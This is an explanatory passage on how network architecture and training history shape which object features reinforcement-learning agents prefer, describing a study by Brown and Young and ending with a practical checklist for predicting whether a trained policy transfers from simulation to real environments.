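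The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, in line with earlier findings about the type of image network these agents used. So the choice between two equally good explanations depended on the network as well as the task.

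Training history also affected the agents' preferences. After Brown and Young trained many of the agents on a second goal, those agents still tended to pursue features of the first. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature's influence grew, and the agents learned less about the second goal's shape. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences. An encoder or policy reused from an earlier project may therefore keep its old preferences, even if it scores perfectly on the new task.

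Brown and Young also built a model with a few variables that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals, including for kinds of sequence it was not fitted to. It works for mazes with simple objects, where they knew every feature in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the features that happen to occur together in a camera image.

### A checklist for predicting transfer

1. **List what the new task depends on.** In the simulator, change one of these variables at a time and compare the abstract states. If a variable has no effect, train the encoder again on images that include it.
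2. **Separate features that training kept together.** Build test levels with the coin away from the wall, or the key in an unusual place. A few dozen deliberate levels are worth more than thousands of random ones.
3. **Test the encoder on real images.** Label a few hundred photographs with the variables that matter, and run the probes that worked in simulation. If they fail, replace or retrain the encoder before touching the policy.
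4. **Move the whole layout.** Shift every object and wall by the same amount. If the agent fails, its abstraction probably contains map coordinates, and symbols relative to the agent or to objects may help.
5. **Replay real actions in the simulator.** Start from the recorded abstract states and compare the predictions with what happened. If a predictor that also receives the history does clearly better, the abstract state is missing something, and a correction like ASTRA's is worth trying.
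6. **Check the skills separately.** A plan of skills transfers only if each skill still ends where the plan expects.
7. **Run the policy in the target environment.** With 60 trials, a measured success rate of 70% is accurate to within about 12 percentage points. Repeat the test with several training runs, since the spread between runs can be larger than that.
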